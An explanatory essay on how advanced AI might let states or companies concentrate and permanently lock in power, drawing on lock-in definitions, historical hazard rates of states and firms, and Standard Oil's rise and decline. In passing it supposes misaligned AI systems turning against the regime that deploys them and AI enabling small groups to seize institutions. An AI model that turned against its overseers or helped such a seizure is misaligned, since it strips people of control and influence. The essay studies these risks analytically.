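# Entrenched power in states and corporations, and how advanced AI could change it

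## What it means for power to be concentrated and locked in

Power becomes more concentrated when a small number of people or organisations come to hold a larger share of it. This has happened many times. Roman emperors, chartered trading companies, royal dynasties and one-party states each controlled much of the wealth, armed force or public office within their reach. None gained power over the whole world or made its power permanent. Rulers died and their heirs wanted other things, rivals caught up, soldiers changed sides, and new technologies made old advantages worthless.

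Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove several of these causes of decline at once. If they are right, powerful institutions, chiefly states and large companies, might be able to use AI to keep their power permanently. The fullest statement of the technical case is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI advanced enough that someone could build a system to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that AGI would make extremely durable institutions feasible, but mostly set aside how likely anyone is to build them.

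Their case also depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or operators intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Alignment affects human power as well as safety, though people usually discuss it as a safety problem. A ruler who staffs an army with AI systems may lose the country to them if they are misaligned, but will have an army that does not mutiny if they are perfectly aligned.

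### Four sources of power

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1986) traced power in human societies to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. In the third volume, he describes power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. He distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain jointly by cooperating. For example, employers and workers fight over wages, but neither group earns anything without the other. AI could greatly increase collective power, through cheaper goods and better medicine, and still leave most people with less say over what happens to them.

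Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and churches and political movements hold a lot of it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Military power is the organisation of concentrated lethal violence. Mann first defined it by "coercion" but later narrowed the definition, because an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker also coerces but has no military power. Political power is the centralised regulation of social life within a territory, and in his account only states have it.

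Critics have objected to separating military from political power. The historian Perry Anderson argued that states have no distinctive power of their own, only a mixture of force and belief. Mann replies that one could say the same of landlords, and that many armed forces never belonged to a state, including feudal levies, guerrillas, criminal gangs and the private army of the British East India Company. The separation is useful here because it lets us describe a company that has soldiers, or a government that has lost control of its soldiers.

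Holders of one kind of power can often convert it into another. The East India Company, a trading business, turned economic power into military power by maintaining an army. In Rome, the military power of the legions contributed to economic development, in what Mann calls the "legionary economy". He considers that rare, so conversion is far from automatic. A very rich company without courts, police or soldiers still depends on a state that has them.

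AI does not fit neatly into any of Mann's four sources of power. Mann had a similar problem classifying science, and concluded that it has greatly increased what humans can do together while giving scientists little power over anyone. Their discoveries mostly serve people who already hold power, as happened with nuclear energy. By the same reasoning, aligned AI would mainly strengthen whoever controls it in the existing four sources, rather than be a fifth. Misaligned AGI would be an exception, because it would act on goals that no human power holder gave it.

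### Concentration, entrenchment and lock-in

Writers often confuse concentration, entrenchment and lock-in. Concentration is a rise in the share of power that a few people or organisations hold. Entrenchment is what power holders do to make themselves harder to remove, such as purging opponents, rewriting election rules or buying up competitors. Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for a very long time.

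Each can occur without the others. Hitler concentrated power in Germany and entrenched himself by crushing opposition, even inside his own party, but his "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after twelve years. The founders of the United States entrenched a constitution that divides power, and its liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years.

Lock-in can also happen without concentrated power. Human extinction is the clearest example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give another, in which many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds a world in which defence requires far fewer resources than attack, so every power, large or small, can keep whatever it held when that condition set in. None of these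 cases requires a hegemon, meaning a state, company or alliance that no combination of rivals can overcome.

Some forms of lock-in may be desirable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, or to build institutions that resist every source of change except democratic voting and moral reflection. The worry about AI and concentrated power is that a few people could both hold most of the power and be unlikely ever to lose it, except to successors they choose, who would be just as secure.

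### Three accounts of lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord uses lock-in to explain existential catastrophe in *The precipice* (2020). In his account, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described one such dystopia as "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and people may never escape. He describes lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation's future "almost impossible to change".

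Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still cannot predict things like the weather.

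MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if history could easily have gone another way, the event's effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects change how good we should expect the future to be. He considers the 2023 definition of lock-in the best available, and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

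A single case illustrates the differences. Imagine a ruler who governs the whole world, does not age, and commands police and soldiers that are all loyal AI systems. She could restore elections by decree at any time, but she never will, and anyone who knew her well could predict that.

Under Ord's wording, whether this world is locked in depends on whose options count. The ruler's subjects find change almost impossible, but she could bring it about by signing an order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject his definition for this reason, and also because of a harder case. If she has handed over to AI successors designed to dislike elections, it is very hard to say whether those successors "can" restore them. The probability definition avoids this problem. If the observer put the chance of elected government in a thousand years at 50% before the ruler took over and at 1% afterwards, the matter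 is locked in, regardless of who has the power to change it. MacAskill agrees about this case, and counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central scenarios that the concept should capture.

If the case were otherwise the same but nobody could tell whether she would eventually abdicate, the long-run form of government might still be open, and lock-in might not have happened under the probability definition. MacAskill would still call her takeover persistently path-dependent. It would have raised the risk of permanently entrenching someone who need never hear an opposing argument. He also thinks that people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be cruel.

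Whether power counts as locked in depends on whether the test is the possibility of change or its probability. A constitution with an amendment procedure that nobody will ever use is open to change by the first test and closed by the second. The probability test is better for comparing past regimes with future ones, because records of how long states and companies have lasted give at least a rough starting estimate. But as its proposers admit, it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain willing to reconsider. It also has no sharp threshold, so a claim that something is "locked in" is vague unless it specifies which feature, with what probability, and for how long.

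### Today's distribution of power

In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours offers the baseline that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Both claims are roughly right but need some correction.

The figure is slightly too low for countries. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of world output with a little over 4% of the world's people. But economists who adjust for differences in price levels between countries find a much smaller American share and put China first.

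A deeper problem with the company figure is that it compares revenue with GDP. 80,000 Hours divides Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion and gets 0.6%. But GDP is a sum of value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Their revenues add up to $7, but they have produced only $4 of output, because the revenue total includes the wheat three times and the miller's work twice.

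A retailer passes most of its revenue on to suppliers. Assuming three-quarters of Walmart's revenue goes on goods for resale, its value added is at most $170 billion, or about 0.15% of world GDP. Subtracting electricity, transport and other purchases would lower the figure further. A company with smaller sales that buys little from suppliers could add more value than Walmart.

The correction strengthens the conclusion. A company's value added cannot normally exceed its revenue, so a company would need sales of more than $1.1 trillion to reach 1%. Walmart's sales were about three-fifths of that.

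Shares of output measure only overall economic power. Political power looks more concentrated, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, by 80,000 Hours' count. Control of the inputs to AI also looks more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies produce a small part of world output, but their position would matter more if AI came to do a large part of the world's work.

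### Two routes to extreme concentration

Until now, power has mostly built up slowly. A state conquers its neighbours, builds a tax administration and uses the revenue to defeat the next rival. A company reinvests profits, buys competitors and wins favours from government. This takes decades or centuries and the cooperation of very many people.

AI might open a different route to concentrated power. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate. With enough AI labour, a small group could attempt something on that scale without persuading anyone. It might use AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through military systems that obey one official. It might grow rich enough to ignore governments, or make it harder for other people to see what is going on. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems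 improve AI systems and progress becomes very fast, could give one developer a lead that nobody else can close.

Stead and Hobbs propose three conditions for calling this extreme: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that earned enormous profits while citizens kept their votes and influence would not qualify. The last condition has the same difficulty as Ord's account, since the immortal ruler could reverse her own regime whenever she liked. It works better if it requires only that almost certainly nobody will meaningfully contest or reverse the disempowerment.

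The AI route to concentrated power may be the same as the old one, only faster. Stead and Hobbs also include a gradual version, in which a country or laboratory slowly gains a lead that reinforces itself. MacAskill describes how short-term entrenchment could grow into lock-in. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

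If rulers have a 90% chance of securing each extension of their power, their chance of securing ten in a row is about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further extensions. If their risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves with each extension, their chance of never failing is about 81%. So even if each term is twice as long as the last, rulers can hold power indefinitely only if their risk of failure also falls quickly.

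An AI that only sped up history would not make regimes and companies more secure, because they would fall faster as well as rise faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that faster thinking would also speed up wars, inventions and shifts of power, so a human ruler might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. 80,000 Hours lists several other reasons to doubt that AI would lock in power: AI progress may level off, competition may keep good models in many hands, voters and legislators may act in time, and would-be dictators may not trust AI systems that could turn on them.

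The argument that AI could make concentrated power permanent depends on AI removing the things that used to end power, such as a ruler's mortality, the strength of outside rivals, and dependence on workers, soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI only speeds up events, the historical record remains a fair guide to what happens next. The record may be much less useful if AI replaces the people who could refuse, because every ruler in it needed them.

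## How long states and companies have lasted

Researchers have collected the lifespans of hundreds of states and tens of thousands of companies, so we can estimate how often they end. Two measures summarise these records. The hazard rate is the chance that an existing state, company or regime ends in a given year. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of states or companies to end.

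### Hazard rates and half-lives

Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, and 7% of the remaining companies close every year. The group loses 70 companies in the first year and 65 in the second. The losses shrink because fewer companies remain, although the risk to each survivor stays the same. After ten years, slightly less than half are left.

If the hazard rate h is constant, the share of a group that survives for t years is

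S(t) = exp(−ht)

Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. The average lifespan is 1 / h. A hazard of 1% a year means a half-life of 69 years and an average lifespan of 100 years. A few very old survivors raise the average above the half-life.

If organisations face a constant hazard, meaning that their risk of ending doesn't change with age, an 80-year-old company is as likely to close next year as one that opened last month. A human's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles roughly every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so it grows about a thousandfold over 65 years.

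Whether an organisation can last forever depends on how its hazard changes with age. If the hazard keeps rising, hardly any organisations get very old. If it is constant, a few get very old but all eventually end. An organisation has a real chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls so quickly that its sum over all future years is finite. The rulers whose risk of failure halved with each extension of their power met this condition.

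### Premodern states

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested whether states become more fragile as they age. They studied 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE using survival analysis, statistical methods for studying deaths in living things and failures in machines. They found that a state's risk of ending in any given year rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level.

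Luke Kemp, one of the co-authors, describes two checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a large databank of historical societies. This check is weaker than it looks, because Kemp had also used Seshat as a source for the original 324 states. The pattern also remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived because families die out or fight over the succession.

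As a made-up example, suppose a new state has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and this risk rises steadily to 0.5% by its 200th year and then stays there. About 55% of states would reach the age of 200, and 1% would reach 1,000. If the risk kept rising at the same pace instead, only about one state in 60,000 would reach 1,000. The levelling-off lets a few states get very old, but they remain at risk. Half of the states that reached 200 would end within the next 139 years, and so would half of those that reached 800.

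Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might weaken with age, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth for a few. The lifespans of states can't show which of these is right. Kemp points to some separate evidence that societies lose resilience, which is that populations among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before they collapsed.

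Some studies find that a state's risk of ending does not rise with age. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE and concluded that a constant hazard described their lifespans well. The average lifespan was about 220 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.45% a year and a half-life of about 150 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, used a much larger database and also found a constant hazard, with a typical lifespan of 300 years, which implies a half-life of about 208 years.

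Arbesman's result may conflict less with the ageing pattern than it seems. The more flexible gamma and log-normal curves fitted his data better, but he preferred a constant hazard because it needs only one parameter and no tested theory favoured the alternatives. In some gamma curves, the hazard rises and then levels off, as Scheffer and colleagues found. Ciliberti's result is harder to reconcile with theirs. The disagreement matters little for long-run forecasts because it mostly concerns a state's first two centuries. All three studies imply a roughly constant hazard after that, and none found that states become safer with age.

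### Deciding when a state has ended

All of these figures depend on what counts as a state and what counts as its end. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that he dated the 324 states using the start and end dates historians commonly accept. Historians mean different things by an "end", however. It can be a full collapse of government and economy, a change in political form, as when Rome went from republic to empire, or just a new ruling group, as when a Chinese warlord founded a new dynasty.

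Historians may disagree by centuries about when a single state ended. The Byzantine Empire's end can be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople and divided the empire's territory, or to 1453, when the city fell to the Ottomans. Scheffer and colleagues therefore used both early and late estimates. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge also describes a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, so a palace coup would not count.

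The choice of cases can bias the results in either direction. Kemp's team left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These include Venice, which the team treated as a city-state, and the Papal States. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024), a summary on Medievalists.net, quotes the team's reasons for excluding the Papal States, including that Roman nobles sometimes had more control over the territory than the popes did. Both polities lasted for many centuries, so leaving them out makes states look more fragile than they were.

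Short-lived polities are also missing, which has the opposite effect. Kemp counted only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, which excludes realms that fell apart when their conqueror died. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 political entities but, with rare exceptions, includes only those that lasted at least 50 years. If historians tend to overlook states that failed quickly, young states will look safer than they were. Part of the rise in risk over the first two centuries may come from these missing failures.

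### Listed companies

Records of companies are much more complete. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age, both overall and within each business sector. Companies were somewhat less likely to die in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares.

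The half-life was about a decade, but the exact figure depends on how researchers treat the nearly 7,000 companies that were still alive when the data ended in 2009. Leaving them out gives a half-life of seven years, which is too low because many of the longest-lasting companies are among them. The standard solution is to count each one as having survived at least as long as the records show, which gives a half-life of between 10.5 and 12 years, depending on the method.

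Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, while business failure, through bankruptcy or liquidation, accounted for only 8%. A company also counted as dead if its owners took it private. The ten-year figure therefore measures how long a company remains separately listed, and many of the businesses, brands and factories continued under another name. The figure is still relevant to power, because a company that a competitor buys loses its independence, much as a state does when a neighbour annexes it.

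Small differences in the annual hazard greatly change the share of companies expected to last a century. With a half-life of ten years, the share still alive halves ten times in 100 years, to about 0.1%. Daepp and colleagues give a much lower figure of 4.5 in 100,000, because they assume a hazard of 10% a year, which implies a half-life of about seven years. Their estimate of 5.8% a year, which includes the companies still alive in 2009, would give 0.3%, more than sixty times as many survivors as a hazard of 10%.

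A constant hazard also can't explain the oldest companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies worldwide followed the same pattern, none should reach 200 years, yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted hundreds of years. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. This is most likely because some companies face much lower hazards than others. Most small family businesses, for example, never list on a stock market, where anyone with enough money could try to buy them.

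### The largest and most powerful organisations

An average hazard can be badly misleading when hazards differ. Suppose half of a group of companies has a hazard of 10% a year and the other half has a hazard of 1%. After a century 18% of the group will survive, nearly all of them from the safer half, whereas the average starting hazard of 5.5% would predict only 0.4%. After 50 years the average hazard among the survivors will have fallen to about 1.1% because nearly all the riskier companies will have gone, even though no company has become safer.

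The organisations that might lock in power would not be average ones. If large organisations are much less likely than small ones to end in any given year, the figures above would understate how long their power could last. Daepp and colleagues found some support for this among companies: those that were larger when they entered the market tended to live longer. But a company can stay listed for decades after losing its dominant position, so its lifespan can overstate how long it held power.

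The largest states seem to have been less durable. *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (NZCity, 2025) reports Kemp's average lifespans of 326 years for states in general and 155 years for empires of more than a million square kilometres. If the yearly risk of ending were constant, it would be about twice as high for these empires as for states in general. Individual empires have varied widely, from 15 years for China's Qin dynasty to about 1,000 for the Byzantine Empire, so size alone is a poor guide to how long any one of them will last.

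A computer simulation suggests one reason why larger states might not last longer. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, agrarian states in Europe, Asia and Africa grow, conquer each other and sometimes collapse from within, when the elite outgrows the opportunities available to it. About 30% of the states collapsed this way, and growing rivals annexed the rest. Few rivals could invade the largest empires, but all of these empires collapsed from within.

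The simulation illustrates why defeating every rival may not be enough to make a ruler's power permanent. Victory removes one way to lose power but leaves the state exposed to the others for longer. The simulation is not independent evidence that large states fail, because it builds the internal mechanism into every state.

### What can outlast a state or company

The end of an organisation doesn't always end the power of the people who ran it. When a competitor buys a company, the shareholders receive money or shares in exchange, and may be richer than before. Kemp points out in the NZCity report that when the Western Roman Empire fell, the church became more powerful and the new Germanic rulers kept many Roman customs. Someone who studied only the dates of states would miss this continuity and record only that the empire ended in 476.

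Imperial China shows that how long power lasts depends heavily on what we measure. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports joint work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, the same as for listed American companies. This implies an average reign of about 14 years.

Dynasties lasted much longer than individual emperors, but rarely more than 300 years. A dynasty that lasted that long would typically have had about 20 rulers. Rule by emperors continued for more than 2,100 years, with interruptions and periods when several men claimed the throne.

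So the chance of losing power in a given year was very different for a particular ruler than for the ruling family, and both were far more likely to lose power than the form of government was to end. The same could be true of power that depends on AI. For example, a company might lose control of its AI systems to a government without ordinary citizens regaining any influence. The rate at which companies fail is therefore a poor guide to how long the citizens' loss of influence would last.

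### From centuries to a million years

Even the longest-lived states and companies in these records have lasted only a short time compared with the lock-in that some people worry about. Forethought claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

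To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a state or company would need a hazard of ln 2 divided by 1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million per year. That is around 100,000 times lower than the hazard of a listed company with a ten-year half-life, and roughly 5,000 to 6,500 times lower than the hazards Ciliberti and Arbesman found for empires. A 90% chance would require a hazard of about 1 in 10 million per year.

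The historical record is too short to show a hazard that low, even if one had existed. The 324 states lasted about 300 years on average, which gives roughly 100,000 years of observation in total. Under a standard statistical rule, if nothing has failed in N years of observation, we can be 95% confident that the hazard is below 3 / N per year. So even if none of those states had ended, we could only conclude that the hazard was below 3 in 100,000 per year, and that limit is still more than 40 times too high.

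The historical record can't support a claim that some institution will last a million years, because nobody has observed one for that long. It also can't rule out such an institution if it would differ from all earlier ones in ways that affect how long it lasts. To judge whether it would, we need to know what ended the earlier ones and how many of those causes AI could remove.

### Four causes of instability

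Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four reasons why states have been unstable:

- **Foreign intervention.** Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
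- **Ageing and death.** A new leader may want different things from the old one, and in democracies each generation of voters differs from the last. The size of this effect is uncertain, since one analysis suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.
- **Technological or social change.** New technologies can favour new values or help them spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
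- **Internal rebellion.** Sometimes a regime's own supporters, such as the army, overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Sometimes rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight them.

The three researchers think AGI could weaken all four causes of past instability. A world government would have no foreign rivals, AI systems need not age, no new technology would let a weak faction overtake a dominant one, and loyal AI systems could replace soldiers who might mutiny. The four causes overlap, and the researchers don't present the list as complete. They argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability.

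A simple model can test the limits of this argument. Each cause has its own hazard, which is the share of surviving states it ends each year, and the total hazard is the sum. Nobody has measured these hazards, but suppose for illustration that foreign intervention ends 0.4% of surviving states each year, ageing and death 0.3%, technological or social change 0.2%, and internal rebellion 0.1%. The total is 1% a year, which gives a half-life of 69 years.

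If a ruler stopped ageing and staffed the army with perfectly loyal AI systems, the annual hazard would fall by the 0.4 percentage points that ageing and rebellion together contribute. The remaining hazard would be 0.6% a year, and the half-life would rise only to about 116 years.

| Causes that remain | Hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.0% | 69 years | 0.005% |
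| Foreign intervention; technological or social change | 0.6% | 116 years | 0.25% |
| Technological or social change only | 0.2% | 347 years | 14% |
| All four, each reduced by 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |

A state or company can last permanently only if nearly every cause that could end it is removed. Removing 90% of the total hazard makes the half-life ten times as long, and removing 99% makes it a hundred times as long. Raising the half-life from 69 years to a million would require removing about 99.993%. Eliminating three of the four causes would fall far short, even if the remaining one were the smallest.

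The gains also grow as more causes disappear. Removing the first 0.4 points adds 46 years to the half-life, and removing another 0.4 points, by also eliminating foreign intervention, adds 231. A regime that had dealt with most threats to its power might therefore not look unusually durable until it dealt with the last few.

In the model, the causes are independent, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. In practice, they are often linked. Losing a war can provoke a coup, for example, so a ruler with no foreign enemies would also face fewer coups. Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study of 324 states, says in the Washington State University release that outside shocks such as droughts are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside the society. If so, a regime that fixed its internal weaknesses would also survive more external shocks, and its half-life would rise by more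 than the table shows.

Causes can also work against each other. A foreign threat may lead rival factions to cooperate, and they may start fighting when the threat disappears. If so, a world government would be safe from invasion but more exposed to civil war.

AI could affect several causes of a regime's fall at once, since an army of loyal AI systems would protect a ruler from both invaders and rebels. A regime's AI systems could also turn against it, which would be a fifth cause. If the chance of that were a constant 0.1% per year, the regime's half-life could not exceed 693 years, even if it had eliminated the other four causes.

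## How companies gain and lose control of markets

A company's power depends largely on whether customers, suppliers and rivals have to accept its terms, so it can lose most of that power and still stay in business. Economists define market power as a company's ability to charge well above its costs without losing its customers to competitors.

Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil industry from the 1870s, is a useful case because records of its market share survive from its peak until just before the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. We can use them to compare the effects of competition and the breakup.

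### From advantage to dominance

A company's lead often begins with economies of scale, meaning that its average cost per unit falls as it makes more units. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and each unit then costs $1 to make. A company that sells 10 million units has an average cost of $11, while one that sells 100 million has an average cost of $2. The larger company can charge $5 and make a good profit, but the smaller one would lose money at that price.

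Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can widen a leading company's advantage. A telephone network with 10 subscribers can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 100 subscribers can connect 4,950. A newcomer with few subscribers has little to offer customers, even if its telephones are better.

A company may also control a bottleneck, a stage of production that everyone needs and few can duplicate, such as a pipeline or a port. It can then charge its rivals more than it charges itself, or refuse to serve them.

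A dominant company can often afford to offer a rival more than the rival would earn by competing. Suppose a monopoly earns $100 million a year, but would earn only $30 million if it had to compete with a rival, which would also earn $30 million. Buying the rival is worth $70 million a year to the monopolist, while the rival's owners give up only $30 million a year. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between those two values, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

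Finally, a large company can use its profits to influence tariffs, licences and other rules that keep competitors out. Such rules can matter a lot even to a company that is already large. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* notes that Royal Dutch Shell entered the American oil market after the government repealed a protective tariff in 1909.

A company usually loses its dominance when part of the market develops outside its control. A new technology or source of supply lets newcomers enter there. The leader may respond slowly because its managers and equipment suit the old product, and the newcomers use their early profits to expand into its main business. Courts and legislators can speed this up by stopping the leader from buying or obstructing the newcomers.

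### How Standard Oil gained control

John D. Rockefeller entered the oil business in 1865 and incorporated Standard Oil of Ohio with his partners in 1870. Its main product was kerosene for lamps. He soon controlled a third of the country's refining, and American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil* attributes much of the company's later growth to his able associates, bank credit and ruthlessness. By the late 1870s, Standard owned or leased about 90% of American refining capacity, according to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966).

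Some of this success came from efficiency. Even the journalist Ida Tarbell, Standard's best-known critic, praised its well-placed plants and close attention to small expenses in a chapter available as The Observatory's *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*. Standard made a similar argument in court, answering the monopoly charges by pointing to its improvements in refining and its investments in large-scale production (Scherer 2010, *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator*).

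The rest of Standard Oil's advantage came from the railways, which began giving it rebates, or partial refunds of its shipping charges, in 1868. In some later years they also paid it "drawbacks" on oil that its competitors shipped. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* attributes much of Rockefeller's dominance to these payments. Werden's *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* cites a case in which a railway charged a small refiner 250% more than Standard and gave Standard the whole difference. If Standard paid 10 cents to ship a barrel, the refiner paid 35 cents, and the railway gave 25 cents of that to Standard.

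The Cato Institute article defends the rebates. Railways had high fixed costs and commonly gave discounts to large shippers who could fill whole trains, and Standard also supplied its own tank cars. This is a reasonable explanation for rebates, but it doesn't explain drawbacks, because Standard saved a railway nothing when a competitor shipped a barrel of oil.

*Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) argues that Standard Oil gained control of refining by policing an agreement among the railways. The railways wanted to keep their rates high by agreeing on how much oil each would carry, but each was tempted to cheat by cutting its rates. Standard shipped so much oil that it could enforce the agreement by moving its shipments between railways until each had its agreed share. In return, the railways helped Standard acquire other refineries and made it hard for new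 ones to start. Refining itself was fairly easy to enter, so Standard's control of it depended on transport, where entry was difficult. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) calls this the then dominant theory, but finds none of the existing accounts fully satisfactory.

Standard then took over more of the transport system. According to Priest, it expanded from refining into the pipelines that gathered oil from wells, then into the long-distance pipelines to the east coast, and later into drilling and retail sales. In 1882 its owners put the shares of nearly 40 companies under the control of nine trustees. The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against this arrangement in 1892, and the owners eventually moved the shares to a holding company in New Jersey, with the same group keeping control throughout.

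### How rivals got around it

Standard Oil's share of refining capacity fell for three decades before its break-up. Williamson and colleagues put it at 90–95% in 1880, 82% in 1899, 70% in 1906 and 64% in 1911. The fall was much larger for some products than for others.

| Standard's share of | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | not given | 85% | 66% |
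| Fuel oil | not given | 85% | 31% |
| Lubricants | 75% or more | 40% | 55% |

Standard kept growing throughout this period. American output of refined oil products grew more than eightfold between about 1879 and 1909. If Standard's share of output was close to its share of capacity, its output grew about sixfold. Standard lost control of the market because the rest of the industry grew faster.

The first large gap in Standard's control of refining opened at Bradford, Pennsylvania, where new wells helped triple the region's crude oil output between 1876 and 1882. Standard couldn't build pipelines and storage tanks quickly enough to handle this oil, so some of it went to independent refiners. By 1884 Standard's share of refining capacity had fallen to about 75%. It later recovered some of the loss, partly by moving quickly into the next big fields, in Ohio and Indiana.

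Standard made a different choice in Texas, where drillers struck a huge oil field in 1901. Williamson and colleagues give three reasons why it did not formally enter: Texas had already taken legal action against the company's marketing affiliate, the crude yielded little kerosene, and Standard's managers thought they had better investments elsewhere. Standard bought only about 10% of the region's oil.

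The newcomers that took the rest included Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, later Texaco. At first they mainly sold fuel oil, which required little refining and which Standard's managers cared less about. When drillers found better crude in Oklahoma in 1905, these companies had the money and experience to compete for kerosene and gasoline customers too.

Demand was also moving away from Standard's main product. Kerosene and other lamp oils made up 86% of the value of the main refined products in 1879, but only 45% in 1909 and 27% in 1914. Gasoline and fuel oil replaced them as people bought cars, and as factories, railways and ships switched from coal.

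Standard could have slowed its rivals by keeping prices low. According to Tarbell's chapter on prices, available as The Observatory's *The Price of Oil*, its managers learned after a failed attempt to raise prices in 1880 that very high prices shrank the market and attracted competitors. The threat of new competitors therefore limited what Standard could charge, even at its peak.

### What the court changed

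A federal court ruled against Standard Oil in 1909 after hearing 444 witnesses, according to GEO ExPro. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 15 May 1911 and gave the company six months to dissolve. By then its share of refining had already fallen by 26 to 31 percentage points, so the break-up can't have caused that decline. From 1899 to 1911 the share fell by an average of 1.5 points a year. At that rate it would have dropped below half by about 1921 without a break-up, though nobody can know whether the trend would have continued.

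The law was partly responsible for Standard's earlier decline, however. *The Petroleum Industry in Transition* (1980) argues that Texas's antitrust and corporation laws helped Gulf and Texaco grow by restricting what Standard could do in the new fields. This benefit was largely accidental, because state officials had little ability to monitor the industry. Without those laws, Standard might have bought its way into Texas as it had elsewhere.

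The effect of the break-up itself is harder to measure. The break-up created 34 companies, but Standard's shareholders received shares in all of them, so the same people still owned the industry's largest businesses. Rockefeller's wealth rose from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The Cato Institute article cites this as evidence that the break-up failed.

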